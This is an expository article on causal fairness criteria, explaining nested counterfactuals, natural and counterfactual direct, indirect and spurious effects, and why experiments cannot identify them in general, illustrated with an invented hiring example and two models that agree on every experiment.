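# Nested counterfactuals in causal fairness criteria and how they are rewritten as single-intervention effects

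## Causal models, the three rungs and a hiring example

Causal fairness criteria define discrimination by how a protected attribute, such as sex, race or religion, affects a decision. Researchers apply them mostly to decisions that an algorithm makes or helps to make, for example in hiring, lending or sentencing. A purely statistical criterion compares outcomes across groups, such as the shares of men and of women whom an employer hires. A causal criterion also depends on why the shares differ. American courts ask a similar question under the doctrine of disparate treatment, which is roughly whether a similar person outside the protected group would have fared better.

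In mathematical form, the question is often what would have happened to a woman if her sex had been different for one purpose (how the employer treats her application) and the same for another (which qualifications she acquired). This is a nested counterfactual, meaning a counterfactual in which one variable takes the value it would have had under another intervention. In general, neither records nor experiments determine its value. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, proved that any nested counterfactual can be rewritten in terms of unnested ones, which can then be split into smaller factors, some of which an analyst can compute. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, applied those theorems to three common fairness measures and derived bounds for the parts that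 the data do not determine.

This work relies on a few ideas about causal models, many of them from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A hiring process with four yes-or-no variables is enough to explain them.

### A hiring process as a structural causal model

Suppose an employer keeps four facts about each applicant. A is the applicant's group, the protected attribute, with a0 for the baseline group and a1 for the comparison group (in formulas A counts as 0 or 1). M is a qualification, Z is the applicant's region, and Y is the decision, with Y=1 if the employer hires the applicant. The example is invented, and these are its data:

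- P(Z=1) = 0.5
- P(a1 | Z=0) = 0.25 and P(a1 | Z=1) = 0.75
- P(M=1 | A, Z) = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.2Z
- P(Y=1 | A, M, Z) = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.4M + 0.2Z

A structural causal model describes a process that could generate such figures. It contains the observed variables and unobserved background factors, written U, which have a probability distribution. Each observed variable has a function that determines its value from its direct causes and some of the background factors. All randomness comes from U. One setting u of all the background factors represents one person, and the functions then determine that person's Z, A, M and Y, in that order. The theory assumes that no variable affects itself through other variables.

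With the simplest functions for the hiring example, each applicant has four independent random numbers between 0 and 1, called U_Z, U_A, U_M and U_Y, and each variable is 1 when its number falls below the probability in the list. The employer hires an applicant exactly when U_Y is smaller than 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.4M + 0.2Z. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) write a model of university admissions in the same way, where U_Y represents the impression the applicant made at interview. Other functions would produce the same four lines of probabilities, and the answers to some questions, but not all, depend on which functions are the true ones.

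An analyst hardly ever knows the functions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, allow for exceptions in fields such as molecular biology and Newtonian physics, but regard recovering a full model as essentially hopeless in many practical settings. But an analyst can often list which variables enter into which function.

### Diagrams, hidden common causes and the standard fairness model

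A causal diagram is a drawing of that list. It has a point for every observed variable and an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the function of the second. An analyst assumes very little by drawing an arrow, because a function may contain a variable and give it no weight. Leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption. For example, an analyst who omits the arrow from A to Y assumes that group affects the decision only through other variables.

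If the same background factor enters two functions, the two observed variables have a hidden common cause, which the diagram shows as a two-headed arrow between them. Parents' education could be such a cause if the employer has no record of it and it affects both the qualification M and, through family connections, the hiring decision Y. Leaving out a two-headed arrow is also an assumption, often a strong one, that the two variables have no hidden common cause.

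Hidden common causes tie variables together in groups that Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, named c-components, short for "confounded components". Two variables belong to the same c-component if a path made up entirely of two-headed arrows connects them. Suppose that one hidden factor affects A and M and a different one affects M and Y. Then A, M and Y form a single c-component, although A and Y have no hidden cause in common, and Z forms a c-component by itself. Tian and Pearl showed that the joint distribution of the observed variables always splits into a product with one factor per c-component, and that observational data suffice to compute every factor. In the hiring example the background factors are independent, each variable is its own c-component, and the product is the familiar one:

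P(z, a, m, y) = P(z) · P(a | z) · P(m | a, z) · P(y | a, m, z)

The arrows in the hiring example follow a template that Plečko and Bareinboim call the standard fairness model. Z affects A, M and Y; A affects M and Y; M affects Y. The covariates Z are variables that the protected attribute does not affect, and the mediators M are those it may affect. Each letter can stand for several variables, or for none, and the analyst need not know how the variables within Z or within M affect one another. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict reoffending. In that example, A is race, Z comprises age and gender, and M comprises juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge.

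The template excludes hidden common causes between these blocks of variables, except between Z and A, where the link may be a two-headed arrow. A two-headed arrow is more natural for region and ethnic group, because region does not cause ethnicity and both depend on where earlier generations settled. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) draw the link this way in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*. The hiring example keeps the plain arrow from Z to A. With a two-headed arrow, Z and A would share a c-component and moving people between regions would no longer change their group, but the effects of changing A would be the same. Schröder and colleagues relax the template further by allowing hidden common causes between A and each of Y, M and Z, with a separate symbol for each.

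Sorting real variables into Z and M is a matter of judgement, and the choice can greatly change the results. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the effect of gender on low income in a version of the Adult census data. With education as the only covariate and weekly working hours as the only mediator, they found a gap of about 19 percentage points, of which the direct effect of gender made up about 16. When they instead used household relationship and native country as covariates, and hours and occupation as mediators, the entire causal effect of gender was about half a point, out of a gap of 17. (The gap does not depend on Z or M, so the data presumably differed somewhat too.) Both analyses assume that gender has no effect on the covariates, which one could reasonably doubt for both education and household relationship.

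### Interventions and the potential response of one person

An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions and the background factors unchanged. The intervention do(a1) puts every applicant in group a1. Because an intervention is defined as a change to the model, the definition also covers ethnicity, even though no one could carry out that intervention in practice.

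The potential response Y_a(u) is the value that Y takes for person u when an intervention sets A to a. Suppose an applicant has U_Z = 0.7, U_A = 0.6, U_M = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.4. Her region is Z=0, because 0.7 is above 0.5, and her group is a0, because 0.6 is above 0.25. In that group and region, the threshold for the qualification is 0.2, so she lacks it. The threshold for getting the job is then 0.1, so the employer turns her down. If an intervention sets A to a1 and her four numbers stay the same, the threshold for the qualification rises to 0.6, so she has it. The threshold for the job becomes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the employer hires her. So Y_{a0}(u) = 0 and Y_{a1}(u) = 1. The employer can record only Y_{a0}(u), because she belongs to group a0.

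Adding up the probabilities of all the people u for whom Y_{a1}(u) = 1 gives P(Y=1 | do(a1)), the hiring rate if everyone belonged to a1. This is a single-intervention effect, a probability under one set of fixed values in one world. It can differ from the observed rate, and the difference between two such probabilities can even have the opposite sign from the difference between the observed rates. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a drug in which 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive, but 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone and 40% would if they gave it to no one. The patients who usually get the drug have a natural resistance to the disease, which accounts for their high survival rate.

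### The three rungs

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* associates the first two with seeing and doing, and the third is usually called imagining. Questions about seeing can be answered from records, for instance what share of a1 applicants the employer hires, P(Y=1 | a1). Questions about doing concern the results of an intervention, such as what share the employer would hire if every applicant belonged to a1, P(Y=1 | do(a1)). Third-rung questions concern one person under two or more incompatible conditions, such as whether an a0 applicant whom the employer turned down would have got the job as a member of a1, P(Y_{a1}=1 | a0, Y=0). *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that questions about doing typically concern future events, while third-rung questions concern events that have already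 happened. A question can belong to the third rung without mentioning the actual decision. For example, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) includes on this rung the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among people who in fact had another, which in the hiring example is P(Y_{a1} | a0).

### The hiring gap and what the records fix

With 2,000 applicants, the probabilities of the hiring example lead to these expected numbers:

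| Group | Region | Applicants | Qualified | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | Z=0 | 750 | 150 | 135 | 0.18 |
| a0 | Z=1 | 250 | 100 | 115 | 0.46 |
| a1 | Z=0 | 250 | 150 | 135 | 0.54 |
| a1 | Z=1 | 750 | 600 | 615 | 0.82 |

The last rate, for example, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, because four fifths of these applicants have the qualification and get the job with probability 0.9, and the rest get it with probability 0.5. The employer hires 750 of the 1,000 members of a1 and 250 of the 1,000 members of a0, so the observed rates are 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.50. Plečko and Bareinboim call such a gap the total variation.

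The problem of identification is whether the records also determine the answer to a causal question. A quantity is identified if an analyst can compute it from the stated data in every model that fits the diagram. Tian and Pearl's formal definition requires any two models with the same diagram and the same distribution of observed variables to give the quantity the same value. Correa and colleagues extend the definition to counterfactuals and let the stated data include experiments. If a quantity is not identified, adding more records of the same kind does not make it identified.

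The hiring rate under do(a1) is identified in the example. The intervention does not change the distribution of regions, so we average the two regional hiring rates for a1 over all applicants, not just those in a1: 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.68. The same calculation for do(a0) gives 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.32. These differ from the observed rates of 0.75 and 0.25 because three quarters of the a1 applicants, but only a quarter of the a0 applicants, come from region Z=1, where the employer hires more readily. The calculation depends on the diagram. If a hidden common cause links A and Y, the same table is compatible with values other than 0.68, and we cannot tell from the records which is correct.

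The gap alone determines much less, because different causal models can produce the same gap. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. In one of their two models, the share of applicants who choose science departments is 20 points higher among men, and those departments' admission rate is 70 points higher than that of the other departments. Gender has no influence on the decision itself, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the other model, the department has no influence on admission, and the university adds 14 points to men's admission rate.

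In the hiring example, 75% of applicants in a1 and 25% of those in a0 have the qualification. An employer who hired all the qualified applicants and nobody else would therefore have hiring rates of 0.75 and 0.25. An employer who ignored qualification and region and drew lots, with a chance of 0.75 for members of a1 and 0.25 for members of a0, would have the same rates. Records of M would distinguish the two employers, but the gap in hiring rates is 0.50 for both. A fairness criterion that divides the gap by causal route has to treat them as opposites, because the first employer selects only on qualification and the second only on group membership.

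## Fairness criteria that contain a nested counterfactual

In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel (1996), an American appeals court said that the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Pearl (2013) expressed this criterion mathematically in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001.

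The hard part is "everything else". In the hiring example, the intervention do(a1) changes a person's group for every purpose, including how likely she is to acquire the qualification, so a comparison of Y_{a1} with Y_{a0} does not keep everything else the same. For only the attribute to change, the employer must treat her as a member of a1 while her qualification stays what it would be in a0. The symbol for the resulting decision is Y_{a1, M_{a0}}, which is easiest to read from the inside out:

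- M_{a0} is the qualification this person would have as a member of a0.
- Its place in the subscript of Y means that an intervention gives M that value, whatever it is for this person.
- a1 is the group that enters the decision itself.

Y_{a1, M_{a0}} is the decision the employer would make about her if she belonged to group a1 but had the qualification she would have had in group a0. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, match the court's wording to the formula in the same way, with a1 as the different sex or race and M_{a0} as "everything else".

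The applicant from a0 who would have got the job as a member of a1 has a U_Y of 0.4. If the employer treats her as a member of a1 but she still lacks the qualification, her threshold for the job is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. She is still unsuccessful, so Y_{a1, M_{a0}}(u) = 0. She lost the job because of her group, but only through its effect on her qualification. An otherwise identical applicant with a U_Y of 0.2 faces direct discrimination, because the employer turns her down as a member of a0, where the threshold is 0.1, but would hire her as a member of a1 even without the qualification.

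Pearl calls the criterion "doubly-hypothetical". Half of the hypothesis is true for someone who belongs to a0, because M_{a0} is her actual qualification, but nobody has observed M_{a0} for a member of a1.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Averages of these individual differences over the whole population are the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. With P(Y) as shorthand for P(Y=1), they are:

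- natural direct effect = P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}) − P(Y_{a0})
- natural indirect effect = P(Y_{a0, M_{a1}}) − P(Y_{a0})

Pearl interprets both effects in terms of hiring. The direct effect is the change in hiring if everyone started out in a0 and employers then had to treat their applications as though they came from a1. The indirect effect is the change if training instead gave members of a0 the qualifications they would have had in a1. If a law prevented employers from learning an applicant's sex, any remaining preference would be due to the indirect effect, which a legislator could try to predict from data collected before the law.

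The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had already defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Pearl kept the definition but called the effect "natural" to emphasise that the mediator may vary from person to person as it naturally would. A controlled direct effect, P(Y_{a1, m}) − P(Y_{a0, m}), contains no nested counterfactual because an intervention gives everybody the same mediator value m. Experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under different names come close to measuring a controlled direct effect, since the researchers decide what the résumé contains.

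Natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the comparison holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. But it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin both with and without the drug. Similarly, if an employer favours a1 only among qualified applicants, the controlled effect is zero at M=0 and positive at M=1, while the natural effect depends on how many people would have the qualification as members of a0.

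### Effects within one group, and the gap

Part of the observed gap may come from differences that the attribute did not cause, such as region in the hiring example. The natural effects leave that part out, because they average over the whole population. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, defined effects within a group, and added one for differences that precede the attribute. For members of a0, the counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects are:

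- Ctf-DE = P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0) − P(Y | a0)
- Ctf-IE = P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0) − P(Y_{a1} | a0)
- Ctf-SE = P(Y_{a1} | a0) − P(Y | a1)

Ctf-DE is the change in the hiring rate of group a0 if the employer treated its members as a1 but their qualifications stayed the same. Ctf-IE is the change in their hiring rate if they already belonged to a1 for every purpose and only their qualifications reverted to what they were under a0. Ctf-SE compares the hiring rates of people from a0 and people from a1 if all of them belonged to a1, so that only earlier differences, such as region, remain. Ctf-SE contains no nested counterfactual, though P(Y_{a1} | a0) is still on the third rung.

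Together the three effects make up the gap, as we can check by writing them out:

Ctf-DE − Ctf-IE − Ctf-SE
= [P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0) − P(Y | a0)] − [P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0) − P(Y_{a1} | a0)] − [P(Y_{a1} | a0) − P(Y | a1)]
= P(Y | a1) − P(Y | a0)

The nested term and P(Y_{a1} | a0) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel. Because the cancellation is only algebra, it holds for any functions and any background factors, including hidden common causes.

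The minus signs are there because Ctf-DE goes from a0 to a1, whereas Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE go from a1 to a0. If a1 makes the qualification more likely and the employer values it, Ctf-IE is negative, and subtracting it adds to the gap. To get from the hiring rate of a0 to that of a1, we first change how the employer treats the members of a0, then change their qualifications too, and finally replace them with the members of a1. In the hiring example, each step raises the rate.

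Pearl showed that measuring every effect from a0 to a1 and adding them up gives the total gap in linear models, where a change and its reversal have equal and opposite effects, but not in general. Suppose everyone in a1 has the qualification, nobody in a0 has it, and the employer hires only qualified members of a1. The gap is 1. Members of a0 would still not be hired if they were treated as a1, because they are unqualified, or if they were given the qualification, because they are still in a0. The direct and indirect effects from a0 to a1 are therefore both 0. With the signs above, Ctf-DE is 0 and Ctf-IE is −1, which gives the correct total of 1.

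Zhang and Bareinboim also have a second formula, which changes the qualification before the treatment. In this example, it attributes the whole gap to the direct effect. Both formulas are correct. When the attribute and the mediator reinforce each other, the direct share of the gap depends on which is changed first.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Zhang and Bareinboim connect these effects to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment corresponds to the arrow from A to Y, the use of the attribute in the decision itself. They prove that Ctf-DE is zero if that arrow is absent, so a nonzero value means that the decision depends directly on the attribute, assuming the diagram is right. Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Here the indirect and spurious effects matter as well. One of their examples is redlining, in which banks refuse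 service to certain neighbourhoods and so disadvantage the ethnic groups who live there.

A gap can be large even when the attribute has no causal effect. In another of their examples, a company hires all applicants with higher education and nobody else. Education makes people in this imaginary society less religious, and the hiring gap between believers and non-believers is as large as it can be. The total, direct and indirect effects of belief are all zero, and the spurious effect accounts for the entire gap.

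Whether such a gap is unlawful depends partly on business necessity, the principle that an employer may use criteria relevant to the job even if they disadvantage a group. Plečko and Bareinboim propose measuring how much of a disparity comes through causal paths that business necessity does not cover. Somebody still has to decide which parts of the disparity are acceptable, because the mathematics can only measure their size.

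### Effects along chosen paths

Business necessity may justify one indirect path but not another. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of physical fitness tests, which may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting, even if men and women get different results. They therefore define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along particular "disallowed" paths in the diagram, and leave the choice of paths to experts in the field. Their method then looks for the probability distribution that keeps this effect within chosen limits while staying as close as possible to the real one.

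Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had her attribute been different only along the unfair paths. They correct each mediator for the unfair influence and keep the rest of its information, instead of changing the distribution.

With two mediators, the nesting can go deeper. Let M1 be education and M2 employment history, and suppose that A affects both, M1 affects M2, and all three affect the hiring decision. An analyst accepts differences that arise from education, but not those that arise because earlier employers preferred members of a1 to equally educated members of a0. The path in question is A → M2 → Y. With brackets in place of subscripts, the decision needed to measure its effect is:

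Y(a0, M1(a0), M2(a1, M1(a0)))

Chiappa and Gillam construct such terms by starting at Y and working backwards. The arrows from A and M1 to Y are not on the path, so A takes the value a0 and education takes the value M1(a0). The arrow from M2 to Y is on the path, so we turn to the causes of M2. Only A acts on M2 along the path, so here A takes the value a1 and education is again M1(a0). The resulting term is the decision about a member of a0 who has her usual education but the employment history that a member of a1 with that education would have had. The path-specific effect is the probability of being hired in this situation minus P(Y_{a0}).

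The term is much harder to handle if the path of interest is A → M1 → M2 → Y. The decision then becomes Y(a0, M1(a0), M2(a0, M1(a1))), which requires the same person's education to take two values, M1(a0) for the hiring decision and M1(a1) for her employment history, M2. Pearl pointed out that such an effect cannot be computed from observational data even without hidden common causes.

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines most of these criteria in one definition, whose two settings are a set of paths and a set of known facts about the person. The attribute changes from a0 to a1 along the chosen paths and stays a0 along the rest, and the decision-maker is fair if the probability of a favourable decision, given the facts, does not change. If the only chosen path is the direct one and the only known fact is that the person belongs to group a0, the definition gives Ctf-DE.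 If all paths are chosen and no facts are known, it gives the total effect, P(Y_{a1}) − P(Y_{a0}). The definition also covers indirect discrimination against a particular person, a case that Wu and colleagues had not found in earlier work.

### Criteria without nesting

The best-known causal criterion, counterfactual fairness, is not nested. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a prediction fair if its distribution for a person with known attributes would be the same had she belonged to another group. The criterion uses her actual qualification and region to infer what kind of person she is, but her qualification may change with her group in the counterfactual. An employer who never looks at group membership A can therefore violate the criterion by selecting on qualification M.

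Counterfactual fairness treats the entire effect of a protected attribute as a problem, and an example from Kusner and colleagues shows why that can be reasonable. A car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. If the insurer ignores ethnicity and sets prices by colour, this group pays too much. Chiappa and Gillam object to treating the entire effect as a problem, since it includes effects such as that of sex on the choice of university department. Kusner and colleagues accept that path-specific versions are sometimes desirable.

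The table lists the main criteria with the quantity that has to be zero.

| Criterion | Quantity | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Y \| a1) − P(Y \| a0) | observational |
| Total effect | P(Y_{a1}) − P(Y_{a0}) | interventional |
| Controlled direct effect | P(Y_{a1, m}) − P(Y_{a0, m}) | interventional |
| Counterfactual fairness | P(Y_{a1} \| a0, m, z) − P(Y_{a0} \| a0, m, z) | counterfactual, not nested |
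| Ctf-SE | P(Y_{a1} \| a0) − P(Y \| a1) | counterfactual, not nested |
| Natural direct effect | P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}) − P(Y_{a0}) | nested |
| Natural indirect effect | P(Y_{a0, M_{a1}}) − P(Y_{a0}) | nested |
| Ctf-DE | P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} \| a0) − P(Y \| a0) | nested |
| Ctf-IE | P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} \| a0) − P(Y_{a1} \| a0) | nested |
| Path-specific effect | for example P(Y(a0, M1(a0), M2(a1, M1(a0)))) − P(Y_{a0}) | nested, sometimes several levels deep |

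### Effects that cancel

Severe discrimination can occur even when demographic parity holds or the total effect is zero. Suppose the employer in the hiring example changes only its hiring rule, so that the probability of being hired becomes 0.4 − 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.2Z. A member of a1 is now 30 percentage points less likely to be hired than a member of a0 with the same qualification and region. But 75% of a1 and 25% of a0 have the qualification, and the same percentages come from region Z=1. These differences raise a1's hiring rate by 20 and 10 points relative to a0's, so the employer hires 55% of each group and satisfies demographic parity. If the penalty were 16 points instead of 30, the groups' hiring rates would differ, but the total effect would be zero, because belonging to a1 also raises the chance of being hired by 16 points through the qualification.

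Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a more extreme case. The gap was 0.009 and the total effect −0.006, both practically zero. Ctf-DE was −0.81 and Ctf-IE was −0.80. They cancel because the formula for the gap subtracts one from the other.

A controlled direct effect would show the penalty in the hiring example, so detecting direct discrimination does not always require a nested counterfactual. But the controlled effect is a less reliable measure of what happens to people with the qualifications they would actually have. In the simulation, the controlled direct effect was +0.66 and the natural direct effect was −0.80, so an analyst who relied on the controlled effect would have been wrong about which group the decision-maker favoured. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect path.

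Opposing effects can also cancel within a nested measure when discrimination favours different groups among different people. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that gives men an advantage of 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women the same advantage among older ones. Half the applicants are older, so the natural direct effect is zero. Among women, younger applicants somewhat outnumber older ones, so the Ctf-DE is 0.036. The full 0.20 appears only when the effect is calculated separately for each age group. A direct effect of zero therefore does not rule out direct discrimination, although a nonzero effect is evidence of it.

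### Which definitions researchers use now

Several recent papers use the effects defined by Zhang and Bareinboim. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) defines them with the same signs as above and uses them to control what a language model writes about invented people. In one example, the user supplies a person's sex and age, and the model adds education, employment and salary. The user wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that pass through education. Employment is then both an outcome and a mediator, as in the example with two mediators. Outside machine learning, *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) defines the direct and indirect effects in the same way, with science clubs and completed science classes among the mediators.

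In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) start from a criterion that requires Ctf-DE, Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE all to be zero. Applying this criterion to an attribute such as age would require comparing many pairs of values, so they replace the differences with derivatives along each path.

Sign conventions vary. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, measure all three effects from a0 to a1, so a positive indirect effect in their paper may correspond to a negative one here. They analyse the COMPAS reoffending scores and report a positive spurious effect of changing race to African-American and a negative direct effect of changing age from young to old. Their paper also covers the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, which *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*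 (2025) adopts for formal proofs about whether an algorithm would have given a loan applicant the same chance if her sex alone had been different.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) applies natural effects inside a language model. The mediator is the activation of one layer, meaning the numbers the layer computes from its input. To obtain the direct effect, the researchers feed the model a text with the protected attribute changed, but give the layer the activation it had for the original text. They can compute the nested term directly because they can run the same network on both texts and copy activations between runs, whereas an employer cannot process the same applicant once as a member of a0 and once as a member of a1.

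## Why experiments cannot settle these criteria in general

The nested term Y_{a1, M_{a0}} is the decision an employer would make about a person as a member of a1 if she had the qualification she would acquire as a member of a0. An experiment can put her in only one group, so it can reveal either M_{a0} or how the employer would treat her in a1, but not both. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) describes the same obstacle for treatments, where no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from her.

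An analyst can sometimes evaluate these criteria by combining experiments on different people. One experiment would give the distribution of M_{a0}, and another would give the hiring rate under a1 for each fixed qualification. But two small models show that this can fail even with unlimited records and the results of every do(...) experiment.

### Two models that agree on every experiment

Both models have two independent fair coins as background factors, U1 and U2, each with the value 0 or 1. There are no covariates. The functions for M and Y are the same in both:

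- M = 1 under a1, and M = U2 under a0
- Y = U1 × M under a1, and Y = 0 under a0

Every member of a1 therefore has the qualification, while members of a0 have it only if U2 is 1. The employer hires qualified members of a1 if U1 is 1, and never hires anyone from a0. The models differ only in who belongs to which group. A person belongs to a0 exactly when U1 = U2 in model 1, and exactly when U1 ≠ U2 in model 2.

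There are four equally common types of people:

| U1 | U2 | M_{a0} | Y_{a1} | Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | Record in model 1 (A, M, Y) | Record in model 2 (A, M, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a0, 0, 0 | a1, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a1, 1, 0 | a0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a1, 1, 1 | a0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a0, 1, 0 | a1, 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four records, once each, so the models produce the same observations. They also agree on every experiment:

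- Any intervention on A replaces the only function in which the models differ, so the results must be the same.
- An intervention on M alone leaves people in their own groups. In both models half the population belongs to a1, and U1 is 1 for half of those people. The employer hires that half if the intervention sets M to 1, and nobody if it sets M to 0.
- An intervention on Y alone leaves A and M as they are in the records. If it also sets M, all that remains is A, which is evenly split in both models.

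In model 1, the members of a0 are the people in the top and bottom rows, and Y_{a1, M_{a0}} is 1 for half of them. In model 2, they are the people in the two middle rows, and Y_{a1, M_{a0}} is 0 for all of them. So P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=1 | a0) is 1/2 in model 1 and 0 in model 2.

The hiring rate is 0 in a0 and 0.5 in a1, and P(Y_{a1}=1 | a0) is 0.5 in both models. The gap of 0.5 therefore divides as follows:

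| | Ctf-DE | Ctf-IE | Ctf-SE | Gap (DE − IE − SE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The same gap is wholly direct in model 1 and wholly indirect in model 2. In model 1, the qualified members of a0 would have got the job if the employer had treated them as members of a1. In model 2, the qualified members of a0 would have been unsuccessful anyway, and the others would have got the job in a1 only because they would have acquired the qualification there. A court that relied on Ctf-DE would find against the employer in one case and not in the other, on identical evidence. (The employer's rule excludes a0 in both cases.)

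The data cannot distinguish the models because M depends on U2 only under a0, and Y depends on U1 only under a1. So no individual's record shows both U1 and U2, but the nested term depends on both.

### The hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this situation is typical. They say that a rung collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every model that matches it on the lower rung also matches it on the higher one. By their causal hierarchy theorem, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of having such a collapse.

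Observational data never determine the results of all possible experiments, whatever the model. Experimental results can determine all counterfactuals in exceptional cases. Suppose a coin determines A, and Y is a copy of A. Experiments then show that Y always equals the value A is set to, which settles how each individual would respond to either value. But in a typical model, some potential response takes different values under two settings of the background factors. The proof builds a second model by swapping those two values with a small probability, in a way that keeps the experimental results the same but changes some joint probability of potential responses.

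So answering a question on one rung requires knowledge from that rung or a higher one. More experiments of the same kind or more computing power cannot replace that knowledge. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a different notion of size. The models that allow substantive causal inference without assumptions form a "meager" set, the topological term for a negligibly small set.

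Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. It compares all models with the same observed variables, and a causal diagram rules out many of those models, which can make a third-rung quantity computable. But the diagram does not help with Ctf-DE in the example above, because both models have the same one. It has arrows from A to M, A to Y and M to Y, and hidden common causes link A with M and A with Y.

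### Nesting and the group a person is actually in

P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0) is on the third rung for two separate reasons. It nests M under a0 within Y under a1, and it concerns the decision under a1 for people who are actually in a0. P(Y_{a1} | a0) has no nesting, but it is on the third rung for the second reason.

The two models differ only when the quantity combines nesting with conditioning on a0. If we drop the condition and look at the whole population, P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=1) is 1/4 in both models, because the outcome requires two coins to show 1. If we keep the condition but drop the nesting, P(Y_{a1}=1 | a0) is 1/2 in both.

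A small change to the example shows that nesting alone can keep experiments from settling a criterion. Suppose a third coin determines the group, independently of everything else, and U1 and U2 are always equal in one version and always opposite in the other. Both versions still produce the same records and experimental results, since nobody reveals both U1 and U2. But the nested decision is 1 exactly when U1 and U2 are both 1, so its probability in the whole population is 1/2 in the first version and 0 in the second. A hidden common cause of qualification and hiring, such as parents' education, could produce this kind of dependence between U1 and U2.

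Experiments can also fail to determine a quantity that conditions on what actually happened. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients take a treatment or not at random. In one model, the treatment makes no difference to anybody. In the other, it saves everyone who would die without it and kills everyone who would survive without it. Experiments cannot distinguish the models, because in both of them half the patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it. Yet a patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have died without it in the first model and survived without it in the second. Conditioning on the group alone is less of a problem when there are only two groups. An experiment gives the overall hiring rate under do(a1), and subtracting a1's contribution, which the records contain, leaves that of a0. Together they therefore determine P(Y_{a1} | a0).

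### Counterfactuals that an experimenter can sample

So far, an experiment has meant an intervention that changes A for every mechanism that depends on it. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) consider a wider class of experiments. They assume that a person can go through each causal mechanism only once. For example, she acquires her qualification once, and the employer decides on her application once. But an experimenter may be able to change the value of A that one mechanism receives without changing the value that the others receive. They call this counterfactual randomisation, and call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through some sequence of physical actions.

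One of their examples is software that issues speeding tickets from traffic videos. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, because pedestrians and other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors edit the videos so that a blue car looks red but keeps its original speed. The software's decisions on the edited videos are samples of the nested counterfactual among blue cars.

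Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) return to this example in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* and add obstacles on the road that affect both the speed and the software's decision but are missing from the data. Even all ordinary experiments combined then cannot determine the nested term, but the edited videos still can. Extending the result from blue cars to all cars also requires assuming that colour has no common cause with speed or with the decision.

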